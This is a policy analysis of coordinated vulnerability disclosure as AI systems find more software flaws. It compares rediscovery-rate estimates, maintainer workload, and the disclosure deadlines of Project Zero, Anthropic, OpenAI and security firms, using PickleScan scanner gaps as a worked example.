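Anthropic pays outside firms to reproduce findings and write reports before maintainers see them. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but that figure does not cover the 3,225 reports that went to maintainers without an independent check. The confirmed findings also include real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

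Checking is slow. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings but reported only 1,862. Duplicates may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet reported many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic's report arrived.

Outside review has also done little to settle disagreements about severity. Anthropic compares Claude's ratings with the outside firms' ratings in 1,868 cases. Claude rated 77% of these findings high or critical, and the firms rated 76% that way. Maintainers appear to rate findings as much less severe. In a smaller set that Garrity examined, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Anthropic says this is because projects have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have access to.

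On 8 October 2026, Anthropic offered maintainers a faster alternative, OSS Scanner. Projects that sign up receive Claude's findings without human review. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic explained that checking findings by hand had become the bottleneck. According to the FAQ for *OSS Scanner*, the service is intended for projects that can already keep up with verified reports. KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) objects that this solves Anthropic's problem by passing the checking on to maintainers.

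The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports that objection. Poireault writes that its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities. The other nine were still undecided, according to VulnCheck, which connects these reports with OSS Scanner. Stenberg had therefore rejected about three quarters of the reports he had decided on. One project cannot represent all 680, but the result is a reason not to expect 94.2% accuracy from unchecked reports.

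KIberblick says that maintainers fixed 80% of the 120 flaws its AI-assisted service found in 15 projects, and it credits checking every finding before reporting it. KIberblick was promoting that service, and the sample is small. Still, careful checking saves maintainers work, though it delays the report.

### Pacing and suggested patches

*Policy Pulse* reported in July 2026 that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic says it considers the severity of a flaw and the number of reports a maintainer already has before getting in touch. A finder and a maintainer can also make a pacing agreement, in which the maintainer says how many reports they can handle at a time and the finder holds back the rest.

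Pacing reports gives maintainers relief, but it also leaves them unaware of flaws still in the finder's queue. Those flaws have no disclosure window and so no publication date. The finder should therefore send the most dangerous flaws first and combine those with the same cause. For PickleScan, one report listing 50 missing names would take less work to handle than 50 reports with one name each. The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse aims to reduce duplicate work between finders.

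Maintainers can also limit their own workload. Since 26 October 2026, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, according to KIberblick. This spares its maintainers the work of keeping these flaws secret, but attackers can read about them before a fix exists.

A suggested patch may not save the maintainer the hardest part of the job. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate and often fixed only some of the vulnerable code. Some patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause.

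Newer models may do better, and most flaws are simpler than these six. For example, a patch that adds a missing name to PickleScan's blocklist is easy to write and check. A patch that changes how the scanner treats unknown imports is harder, because someone has to decide how many harmless models the scanner may reject. A suggested patch saves the maintainer some writing, but they still have to understand the flaw well enough to tell whether the patch is right.

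Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software, as announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits pay for the use of a model but do not directly pay volunteers for the hours they spend reviewing its output.

### When a maintainer does not reply

By November 2026, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, or 71%. Some maintainers fixed the flaw without ever replying, so a researcher who hears nothing should check the newest version of the software before assuming that nobody has read the report.

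If the flaw is still there, the researcher can try another contact and then a coordinator. Anthropic's disclosure policy says the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply. Huntr's staff used to handle this step for researchers by deciding on reports when maintainers did not, but this ended with Huntr's open-source programme.

The last resort is to disclose the weakness publicly without the maintainer's cooperation. *How to report a security issue in an open source project* says this is justified once a good-faith attempt to fix the problem privately has failed. It recommends a blog or forum post with a permanent address, since social media posts are harder to find and link to.

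### When a maintainer calls the behaviour intended

Maintainers usually have the final say on whether a report describes a flaw in their software. Anthropic generally accepts a maintainer's view of severity, but may make an exception if there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. Huntr generally respected a maintainer's wishes about issuing a CVE, but reserved the right to issue one against those wishes if a flaw put many users at significant risk.

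One such dispute arose when the TorchServe team refused to close a loading path that Liu and colleagues had reported. The researchers had good reason to report it, because scanners covered such paths poorly and users may trust a file that a scanner has passed. But the program was working as the maintainers had designed it, and removing a feature can break the work of people who depend on it. PyTorch's policy on untrusted models also supports the maintainers' view.

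Under its old guidelines, Huntr usually treated a local library's ability to open pickle files as information, not as a flaw that needed fixing. It made an exception for software that let remote users upload a pickle file and so run code on someone else's server. By this standard, the TorchServe team's position is reasonable if the person running the server chooses the model. It is much weaker if a stranger can supply the file over the network, because the server's owner has not agreed to run that stranger's code.

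A researcher who cannot persuade a loader's maintainers to fix a problem can ask them to document the risk. The researcher can also report the same path to scanner maintainers, whose tools may be able to detect it without a change to the loader. Once the loader's maintainers have ruled out a fix, waiting for one is no longer a reason to keep the problem private, but the scanner maintainers may still need time to respond.

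## What decides how long a weakness should stay private

A researcher choosing a disclosure window has to weigh how long the maintainer needs to fix the weakness against the risk that someone else will find it. That risk grows the longer the weakness stays private.

### A simple cost model

The choice depends mainly on four quantities:

- the time to fix, from the private report until users can get a corrected version
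- the rediscovery rate, or how quickly other people find the weakness independently
- the harm per day before publication, if an attacker has found the weakness
- the harm per day after publication, while there is still no fix

If the rediscovery rate, r, is constant, the chance that nobody else has found the weakness shrinks by the same proportion every day, and the chance that somebody finds it within time T is 1 − exp(−rT). For example, a 5.7% chance of rediscovery in a year corresponds to a rate of about 0.059 per year. Ninety days is 0.247 years, so the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is 1 − exp(−0.059 × 0.247), or about 1.4%.

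| Assumed chance of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% in a year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% in a year | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 50% in 30 days (hypothetical) | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |

Shortening the window from 90 days to 30 avoids a rediscovery before publication in about one case in 100 if the rediscovery rate is 5.7% a year, and in more than one case in three at the hypothetical rate in the last row.

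Rediscovery is harmful only if the finder is an attacker. Another researcher who finds the weakness will probably report it too, which may give the maintainer a reason to fix it sooner. If 20% of weaknesses were rediscovered each year, and attackers made one in ten of those rediscoveries, the chance of an attacker finding a given weakness within 90 days would be about 0.5%.

While there is no fix, the researcher can compare the expected harm from keeping the weakness private for one more day with the full daily harm after publication. The expected harm from secrecy is the harm an attacker could do that day, multiplied by the chance that an attacker already knows about the weakness.

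Suppose a published weakness does a quarter as much harm per day as a secret attacker would, because most users turn off the affected feature after the warning. Publishing is then better once the chance that an attacker has found the weakness passes 25%. It reaches that level after about 470 days if attackers have a 20% chance of finding the weakness within a year, and after about 12 days if they have a 50% chance of finding it within 30 days.

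However, publication tells many attackers at once. If that does at least as much harm per day as an attacker who secretly knows of the weakness, waiting for the fix is better no matter how high the rediscovery rate is. A high rate therefore justifies publishing an unfixed weakness only if the warning also helps users protect themselves or the deadline brings the fix forward.

### Measurements from 2017

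Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure rediscovery and reached different results. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, written for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits, or programs that attack a particular weakness, which a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the weaknesses in the group's stock in the median year, and 0.87% in the median 90-day period. The yearly figures varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

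The same data support a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart fitted a constant-rate model to 127 exploits with usable dates and estimated that a weakness stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. Under that model, the chance of discovery is 13.5% in a year and 3.5% in 90 days. The two calculations used different sets of exploits, and the median behind the 5.7% figure gives little weight to unusually bad years, so that figure is best treated as a low estimate. Neither calculation counts attackers who found one of the weaknesses and kept quiet.

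*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports in the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Of 2,679 weaknesses, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report from a different party. The rate was 21.9% for Android, 14.0% for Firefox, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL.

The OpenSSL figure is based on only two duplicates, and the project's records are incomplete. For example, the serious Heartbleed flaw had been in the code for years when two groups found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

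Herr and colleagues had to correct their own data as well. The first version of their paper, summarised in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% within a year. They then found that some of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's automatic testing system repeating itself, or from one person reporting the same bug twice.

Their data also cast doubt on the constant rate, because more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. The last column below shows the three-month figure that the formula would predict from the one-year figure.

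| Software | Rediscovered within one month | Within three months | Within one year | Three months, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 6.9% | 9.5% | 10.2% | 2.7% |
| Android | 13.9% | 20.2% | 21.9% | 6.0% |

For these programs, the formula greatly underestimates the risk in the first months. It also gives a wrong estimate of the benefit of a shorter window, because many rediscoveries happen so early that even a 30-day window would not prevent them. One likely reason is that some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. But part of the pattern comes from the method, because Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until a fix became public, and quick fixes left little time for late duplicates to appear.

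Herr and colleagues rejected RAND's 90-day figure of less than 1%, and objected that other researchers could not check RAND's small, secret dataset. Ablon and Bogart had chosen that data to resemble what an intelligence agency might hold, whereas Herr and colleagues used bugs reported to vendors. A weakness that a researcher reports to PickleScan's maintainers is more like those bugs, so Herr and colleagues' higher rates are probably the better guide. But neither study measured how often attackers find a weakness that is still private.

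Severity may affect the rate too. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicates for 16.9% of its most serious flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels. Silvanovich (2026), writing on behalf of Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that severity doesn't affect whether attackers find a flaw. Bugcrowd's figures suggest that less severe flaws may be easier to find, although they describe bounty hunters, not attackers.

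### Rediscovery by AI systems

If many people give the same code to similar AI models, they may find the same flaws at about the same time. Project Zero and Anthropic both cited a higher risk of this when they announced shorter deadlines in November 2026. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) mentions "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery". Neither organisation gives a figure.

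Maintainers had reported the same problem months earlier in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list. Lang (2026), from Red Hat's cryptography team, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues during embargoes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said duplicate reports were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Another participant was tempted to stop embargoing AI-found flaws, and Coopersmith (2026) replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and several DNS servers seemed to agree.

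Only Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, gave a number, estimating that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba were reported more than once. That is well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, but it is an informal estimate for one project, with no time period and no earlier Samba figure for comparison.

A contributor who signed as ROI AI had seen little evidence of duplicates, having sent about a dozen reports to one major project without anyone calling any of them a duplicate. Twelve reports are too few to settle the matter, because even if 12.7% of reports had duplicates, a sample of twelve would contain none about one time in five.

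In 2026, the security vendor Echo tested how much AI models' findings overlap by giving three models the same code from three open-source projects, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*. After Echo removed false alarms and repeats, 121 potential issues remained. One was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one. The overlap is larger when measured per model, since on average about 30% of a model's findings also appeared in at least one other model's results.

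The flaws people find overlap more when they use the same model. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two runs of each model on the same benchmark. Of the confirmed flaws found in at least one run, between 35% and 83% were found in both. A researcher's embargo may therefore be at greater risk from someone using the same model than from someone using a different one.

Attackers do not always need the newest model to find a weakness. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten less advanced models could find flaws that AI systems had already discovered. Given extra context, all ten found the same 21 flaws and all missed another 11. The models found 71% to 100% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 16% to 62% of those in C. The test did not cover Python, the language PickleScan is written in, so it is weak evidence of how easily these models would find scanner gaps.

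These experiments measure what happens when someone examines the same code, but the rediscovery rate also depends on how often people examine it. The results make a rise in rediscovery plausible but do not provide a value of r for the formula.

The rate may also change suddenly during an embargo. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a private flaw well before the public patch, even though the developer knew only roughly what it was about. If this happens often, a small leak could do almost as much damage as publication. Each additional person who knows about the weakness makes a leak more likely.

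### Harm before and after publication

Attackers are not known to have used most published weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, or 1.3%. The rate for all vulnerabilities was about the same. A few weaknesses therefore cause most of the harm, and the researcher usually cannot tell in advance which ones.

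Secrecy did not always protect users. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that, of the few vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks in the first half of 2026, about 23% were attacked on or before the day of disclosure. Half were attacked within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days the year before.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and software vulnerabilities, found no noticeable drop in the time from disclosure to attack. It discusses CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, while Joos used VulnCheck's data, so the two may cover different attacks. It is still uncertain how much faster attackers have become after publication.

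Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks on secret vulnerabilities slowly increased until publication, then fell rapidly. Releasing a patch for a previously unknown vulnerability caused a spike in attacks. Publication can still be harmful despite the later fall, since attacks could jump on the first day. Bagnall warned that language models now make it easier to create an attack from a patch or an announcement, which makes it more important for everyone to patch at the same time.

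### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

A deadline can help users even if the maintainer always meets it, because the prospect of publication may bring the fix forward. The strongest evidence for this is about publication itself. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors who respond this strongly to publication probably also work faster to release a patch before an announced publication date. But the study predates the thousands of AI-generated reports that maintainers now face.

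Publication seems to have less effect on the companies that use the software. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, publishing attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start without making companies fix the problem more urgently. This is a reason not to publish attack code early, but a deadline alone may still hurry the maintainer.

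Recent fix times don't clearly show how long a weakness should stay private. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days. In the latest quarter covered by *SoK*, the median fix took 148 days, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, and the median leaves out flaws that vendors have not fixed. Chrome is faster, with a median for outside reports of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days, perhaps because those flaws were easier to confirm or fix.

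*SoK* concludes that vendors are still meeting their deadlines, which is true of Chrome but hard to reconcile with the Zero Day Initiative's latest median. Neither set of figures compares similar flaws with and without a deadline, so neither can show whether deadlines caused the faster fixes. Project Zero introduced its earlier policy partly to encourage faster patching, but Silvanovich's account of the policy that replaced it gives no fix times to show whether it did.

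Vendors told Project Zero that a deadline can also have unwanted effects. They might fix a flaw with a deadline before a more serious one without a deadline, or stop trying if they cannot meet the deadline. The second concern seems especially relevant to small open-source projects, where a volunteer cannot hire more staff to meet a shorter deadline.

Hurried fixes can also do harm. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies in November 2026, which suggest that the rush to patch is breaking systems. In tests by Mierczuk and colleagues, AI-written patches sometimes closed the immediate hole but also changed how the program behaved. The time allowed for a fix should therefore include testing, even if a model can write the patch in minutes.

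### Applying the model to a scanner gap

Adding a missing name to PickleScan's blocklist takes one line. Most of the time goes into checking the report, releasing the new version and waiting for hubs to adopt it. Until then, users have a good workaround, since they can refuse pickle files from strangers. Keeping the weakness private for a few weeks should usually be enough for a single missing name, provided someone is available to maintain the scanner.

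The other weaknesses in the class remain unfixed, however. If a blocklist lacks N dangerous names and people find each one independently at a rate of r per day, the chance that someone finds at least one within T days is 1 − exp(−NrT). With 50 missing names, each with a 5.7% chance of being found in a year, the chance that someone finds at least one within 90 days is 51.5%. Adding one of those names to the blocklist reduces that chance only to 50.8%.

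Fifty is realistic, because PickleScan missed 50 of the 57 gadget files in the test by Pradhan and colleagues. The assumption of independence is less realistic, because a program that finds one such function is likely to find others, as the search by Liu and colleagues did. An advisory about one missing name also shows attackers what to look for next.

If researchers kept quiet until the maintainers had fixed the whole class of weakness, they might wait indefinitely while users went on trusting the scanner's "safe" label. It makes more sense to keep the specific function names between researchers and maintainers for a short period, and to warn users early that the scanner can miss files of this general kind. Attackers can already read in published research that blocklists are incomplete, so a warning without function names gives them little new information.

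The case for waiting is stronger when a scanner misreads a type of file. The maintainers can correct that error completely, and publishing the details before then would let an attacker hide even a well-known harmful instruction from the scanner. Unless attackers are already exploiting the error, the researcher should keep the details private while the maintainers are making progress on a fix.

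## Published deadlines compared

Researchers on security teams rarely choose a disclosure window case by case, because many teams publish a standard deadline and attach it to every report. The deadline is the date by which the finder intends to publish, and the maintainer has not agreed to it. PickleScan's maintainers could therefore receive reports from two teams in the same week with different publication dates.

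Most of these policies cover third-party software in general. They do not mention model scanners or loaders, and they apply to PickleScan or vLLM just as they do to a web browser. Two of the policies below come from AI security companies, HiddenLayer and Mindgard, but only Mindgard's has special rules for flaws in AI systems.

### Project Zero and Google

On 13 November 2026, Google's Project Zero adopted a rule it calls "Full X". Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes the details of a flaw X days after notifying the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. X is now 90, and Project Zero plans to reduce it to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Neither the policy nor the announcement says whether a report sent in January 2027 will keep its 90-day deadline after the February change.

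Project Zero tried a similar rule in 2020, under which it would publish a bug on day 90 even if the vendor fixed it on day 20 (Willis, 2020). A year later, the team replaced that rule with one known as 90+30. If a vendor fixed a bug on time, Project Zero held back the technical details for 30 days after the fix so that users could install the fix (Willis, 2021).

Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, writes that the extra month is gone. This is true for a vendor who needs the full 90 days, but a vendor who fixes a bug quickly now gets more time before publication. For a bug fixed on day 20, Project Zero would have published on day 50 under the 90+30 rule. It now publishes on day 90, and from February it will publish on day 60. Compared with the 90+30 rule, the 60-day rule brings publication forward only for fixes that take more than 30 days.

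Under the new rule, Project Zero also no longer has to decide whether a flaw counts as fixed. Silvanovich writes that the team often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a bug was fixed, especially when the code ran on the vendor's own computers. The same question arises with scanner gaps, because PickleScan's maintainers may have released a fix that a model hub has not yet installed.

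Google has a separate company-wide policy of sharing details after 90 days or when the vendor releases a fix, whichever is sooner. If a flaw were fixed on day 20, its details could therefore become public that day if another Google team had reported it, but not until day 90 if Project Zero had reported it.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others. If a patch comes out sooner, Anthropic aims to share details then. These deadlines apply only to reports sent from 1 January 2027. Earlier reports keep the old 90-day deadline.

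Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch is available before publishing full technical details. Its old policy had the same structure with a 45-day wait, and Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* called that policy's statements contradictory. They are compatible if Anthropic first publishes a limited warning and later the full account. However, Anthropic does not define what it publishes first, so a maintainer cannot tell from the policy how much attackers will learn on the day of the patch.

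OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no standard deadline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the explicit consent of the vendor or maintainer. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, the maintainer cannot be reached, or the maintainer has not acted with "appropriate diligence", among other reasons. It may also pass the report to a coordinator such as CISA without consent.

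### Three security companies

HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* has a 60-day disclosure window, which starts when HiddenLayer discovers the flaw or receives a report of it, not when it tells the vendor. If its researchers take two weeks to write up the flaw, the maintainer has 46 days left. HiddenLayer also sells a model scanner, and it asks anyone who finds a flaw in its own products to give it at least 90 days' written notice, 30 days more than it normally gives others.

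Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives conflicting deadlines. The introduction sets a 90-day deadline, but the detailed timeline has Mindgard publishing 30 days after its first report. A passage on active exploitation also treats day 30 as the normal publication date. A maintainer who hears from Mindgard should ask for the publication date in writing.

Under Mindgard's rules for AI systems, a remedy may be a filter or a retrained model instead of corrected code. Mindgard will consider the time needed for retraining when a company asks for an extension, if the company protects users in the meantime. It may not accept a remedy as complete if an attacker can get around it by rewording a prompt. A PickleScan fix would fail a comparable test if it added one missing function to the blocklist but left off others with the same effect.

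Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still follows the 90+30 rule and describes it as similar to Project Zero's, which is no longer accurate. Under this policy, a later fix can also lead to earlier publication. If a vendor releases a patch on day 90, Trail of Bits publishes on day 120, so users have 30 days to install it. If the vendor gets a 14-day grace period and releases the patch on day 100, Trail of Bits publishes on day 104, so users have four days.

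| Policy | Length | Clock starts | Extension | Silent maintainer | Active exploitation | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Notice to vendor | Rare exceptions | Same deadline | 7 days | 13 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | 30 days for high and critical, 45 for others, or when patched | Report to maintainer | 14 days | Coordinator after 15 days, same deadline | 7 days, plus 7 on request | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
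| OpenAI | No fixed length | None | None needed | May publish | May publish | Text dated 22 September 2025 |
| HiddenLayer | 60 days | Discovery by, or report to, HiddenLayer | 30 days | 45 days | May publish sooner | Undated |
| Mindgard | 90 or 30 days | First private report | Up to 30 days, renewable | Possible coordinator after 30 days, then publication | May warn users before day 30 | Undated |
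| Trail of Bits | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely patch | Notice to vendor | 14 days | 90 days | May publish sooner | Undated |

Only Project Zero and Anthropic commit to a specific number of days for flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero follows Google's company-wide seven-day rule in these cases. Google concedes that seven days may be too short for a vendor to release an update, but considers it long enough to publish advice, such as how to turn off the affected service.

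### One report under six policies

Suppose a researcher discovers a high-severity gap in PickleScan on 1 March 2027 and reports it the same day. The table shows when each organisation would publish in three situations: the maintainers release a fix on day 20 (21 March), they are still working on a fix, or they never reply.

| Policy | Fixed on 21 March | No fix, maintainers in contact | Maintainers silent |
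|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Details from 21 March, full details about 20 April | 31 March, or 14 April with extension | 31 March |
| Project Zero | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April |
| OpenAI | When the maintainers agree | No date | No date, but may publish |
| HiddenLayer | 30 April, or earlier by agreement | 30 April, or 30 May with extension | 15 April |
| Mindgard | 31 March or 30 May | 31 March or 30 May, plus any extensions | 31 March at the earliest |
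| Trail of Bits | 20 April | 30 May, or 13 June with grace period | 30 May |

If the maintainers fix the gap promptly, Anthropic and Trail of Bits would both publish full details about 20 April, and Project Zero ten days later. The extra ten days could help users of a hub that is slow to install the new scanner. They could also delay hubs and companies that want the details to check whether the fix works, although the maintainers can ask Project Zero to publish sooner.

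Without a fix, the differences are much larger. Anthropic would publish on 31 March, two months before Trail of Bits. The maintainers could delay Anthropic's publication by two weeks if they were making progress and asked for more time. They could also move the deadline to 15 April by rating the gap as medium, because Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating.

A vendor's silence does not change the publication date under Project Zero's and Trail of Bits' policies. HiddenLayer regards a vendor as unresponsive after 15 days and publishes after 45. Anthropic aims to contact a coordinator after 15 days, on 16 March, which leaves the coordinator another 15 days to find someone who can fix the flaw. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* normally allows 120 days, but if the Initiative cannot reach the vendor, it may publish 15 business days after its first attempt at contact, which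 in this case would be 22 March. The flaw could therefore be public by the time a volunteer returns from three weeks off.

These dates also assume that only one organisation has found the flaw. If Anthropic and Trail of Bits both reported it and the maintainers had no fix, Anthropic's publication on 31 March would make Trail of Bits' later date largely irrelevant. Project Zero promises on its policy page to release its own details immediately once another party has made them public, whereas Silvanovich describes this as optional. If AI makes rediscovery more common, the shortest deadline will more often determine when a flaw becomes public.

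### Anthropic's overdue and unreviewed findings

A published deadline does not guarantee publication on that date. When Anthropic announced the shorter deadlines on 16 November 2026, it acknowledged that it had reported some high and critical flaws more than 90 days earlier and had not made them public. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days and will then publish the reports on its dashboard. It did not say how many overdue high and critical flaws there were or mention overdue flaws of lower severity.

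The delay had begun months earlier. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. Anthropic may have had good reasons to wait in some cases, since its policy allows extensions and a slower pace for overloaded projects. But a maintainer who saw these deadlines pass had little reason to treat the next one as firm.

The new deadlines also leave out AI-discovered findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to them. The gap could affect a large share of Anthropic's reports, because 63% of the reports on its dashboard in early November had gone to maintainers without the usual outside check. Some of these may have had another form of human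 review, so the share without a stated deadline could be smaller.

Treating unreviewed findings differently makes sense because the maintainer still has to check them. However, Anthropic shortened its deadlines because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, and they are just as likely to find a real flaw that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic could start the 30 or 45 days when the maintainer confirms the finding, and set a later final deadline in case the maintainer never checks it.

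### Whether severity should set the deadline

Anthropic gives maintainers 15 fewer days for a high or critical flaw than for a less serious one. The Zero Day Initiative has used a similar system since 2022 for flaws left behind by faulty patches. *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* (Gorenc, 2022) set deadlines of 30 days for most critical flaws that attackers were exploiting or were expected to exploit, 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws if the first patch gives some protection, and 90 days for less urgent cases.

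Project Zero sets its deadlines regardless of severity because, in Silvanovich's view, severity does not affect whether attackers find a flaw. A vendor may reasonably accept the risk of a minor flaw, such as a crash that nobody can exploit, but attackers can still find it.

In the cost model from the previous section, greater severity does not by itself favour a shorter window, because it raises the harm from both secrecy and publication. A critical flaw does more harm than a minor one if it is attacked in secret, and also if it is published before a fix exists. This supports Silvanovich's conclusion, unless attackers find severe flaws at a different rate, and the evidence on that is thin.

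Severity tiers help maintainers decide what to fix first. Under Anthropic's policy, the most serious flaws have the earliest deadlines, so a maintainer who receives ten reports on the same day and has time for three will probably begin with those. Project Zero has less need for tiers because it reports only flaws of substantial severity with a demonstrated effect on security, whereas Anthropic also reports minor ones.

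The disadvantage of tiered deadlines is that someone has to settle the severity rating. Sonatype and JFrog scored similar PickleScan gaps at 5.3 and 9.3, which under Anthropic's policy would mean deadlines of 45 and 30 days respectively. A maintainer who wants more time also has a reason to choose the lower rating. A single deadline avoids disputes over ratings and is easier to justify for scanner gaps, at least until scorers agree on what the ratings should measure.

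In its rule on public reports, curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives low- and medium-severity flaws no private period, whereas Anthropic gives them the longest one. Anthropic's tiers reflect the danger to users, while curl's rule also reflects the work that secrecy creates for maintainers.

*Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) describes the work an embargo requires and urges other projects to copy curl. Maintainers under an embargo have to remember who knows about each flaw. They cannot put the fix in the project's public code, run their usual automatic tests on it, or ask the wider community to review it. Bressers argues that volunteers cannot be expected to do this for a hundred reports a month, and that most leaks happen because someone forgets one of the many steps.

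Bressers calls the likely benefits speculation and accepts that leaving a critical flaw in a public tracker for months might help attackers. This is less of a concern under curl's rule, which keeps high and critical flaws private. But if PickleScan followed that rule, a flaw's score would determine whether it stayed private. The flaw that Sonatype rated 5.3 would have become public on the day it was reported, before anyone could fix it, even though others scored it 9.8 under an older system.

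Finders will also need to adapt if more projects follow curl. OpenAI says it generally follows a maintainer's reporting procedure but avoids public trackers by default. It cannot do both for a medium-severity flaw in curl, although its policy lets it choose a different procedure.

### Whether fixed dates are better than negotiated ones

According to Project Zero (2019), its researchers let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade before the team adopted deadlines. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. After the team introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero chose these two examples itself, and other changes at the companies may have contributed, but the examples fit the earlier research showing that publication makes vendors release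 patches sooner.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) argues for open-ended disclosure dates. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly and require closer work with maintainers. Seventeen months later, Project Zero and Anthropic cited the same progress in AI as a reason for shorter deadlines. OpenAI was concerned with how hard the flaws would be to fix and the other two with how soon attackers would find them, but both concerns can apply to the same flaw.

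OpenAI's argument has little force for a missing name in a scanner's blocklist, which is simple to correct, but it is much stronger for a redesign of the scanner, which could take months. Anthropic makes an exception and agrees on a timeline with the vendor if the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or if the fix requires a change to a technical standard.

Another objection to strict deadlines is that disclosure depends on cooperation. Fox (2026), of the software company Red Hat, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Negotiation can build that trust, but it takes time. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich writes that the parts of its old policy that required agreement were becoming "unmanageable".

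An open-ended disclosure date can also make planning harder for maintainers. OpenAI decides for itself whether a maintainer has shown enough diligence, and it states that nobody may rely on its policy. A volunteer has more freedom with a report from OpenAI than with one from Project Zero, but does not know when OpenAI will disclose the weakness.

The main objection to a fixed date is that the finder may publish a flaw before users have a fix. Project Zero answered in its 2019 explanation that publishing at that point does not meaningfully help attackers. Its reports usually described only one part of a working attack, and attackers able to build the rest could probably find other flaws on their own. Patches also tended to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

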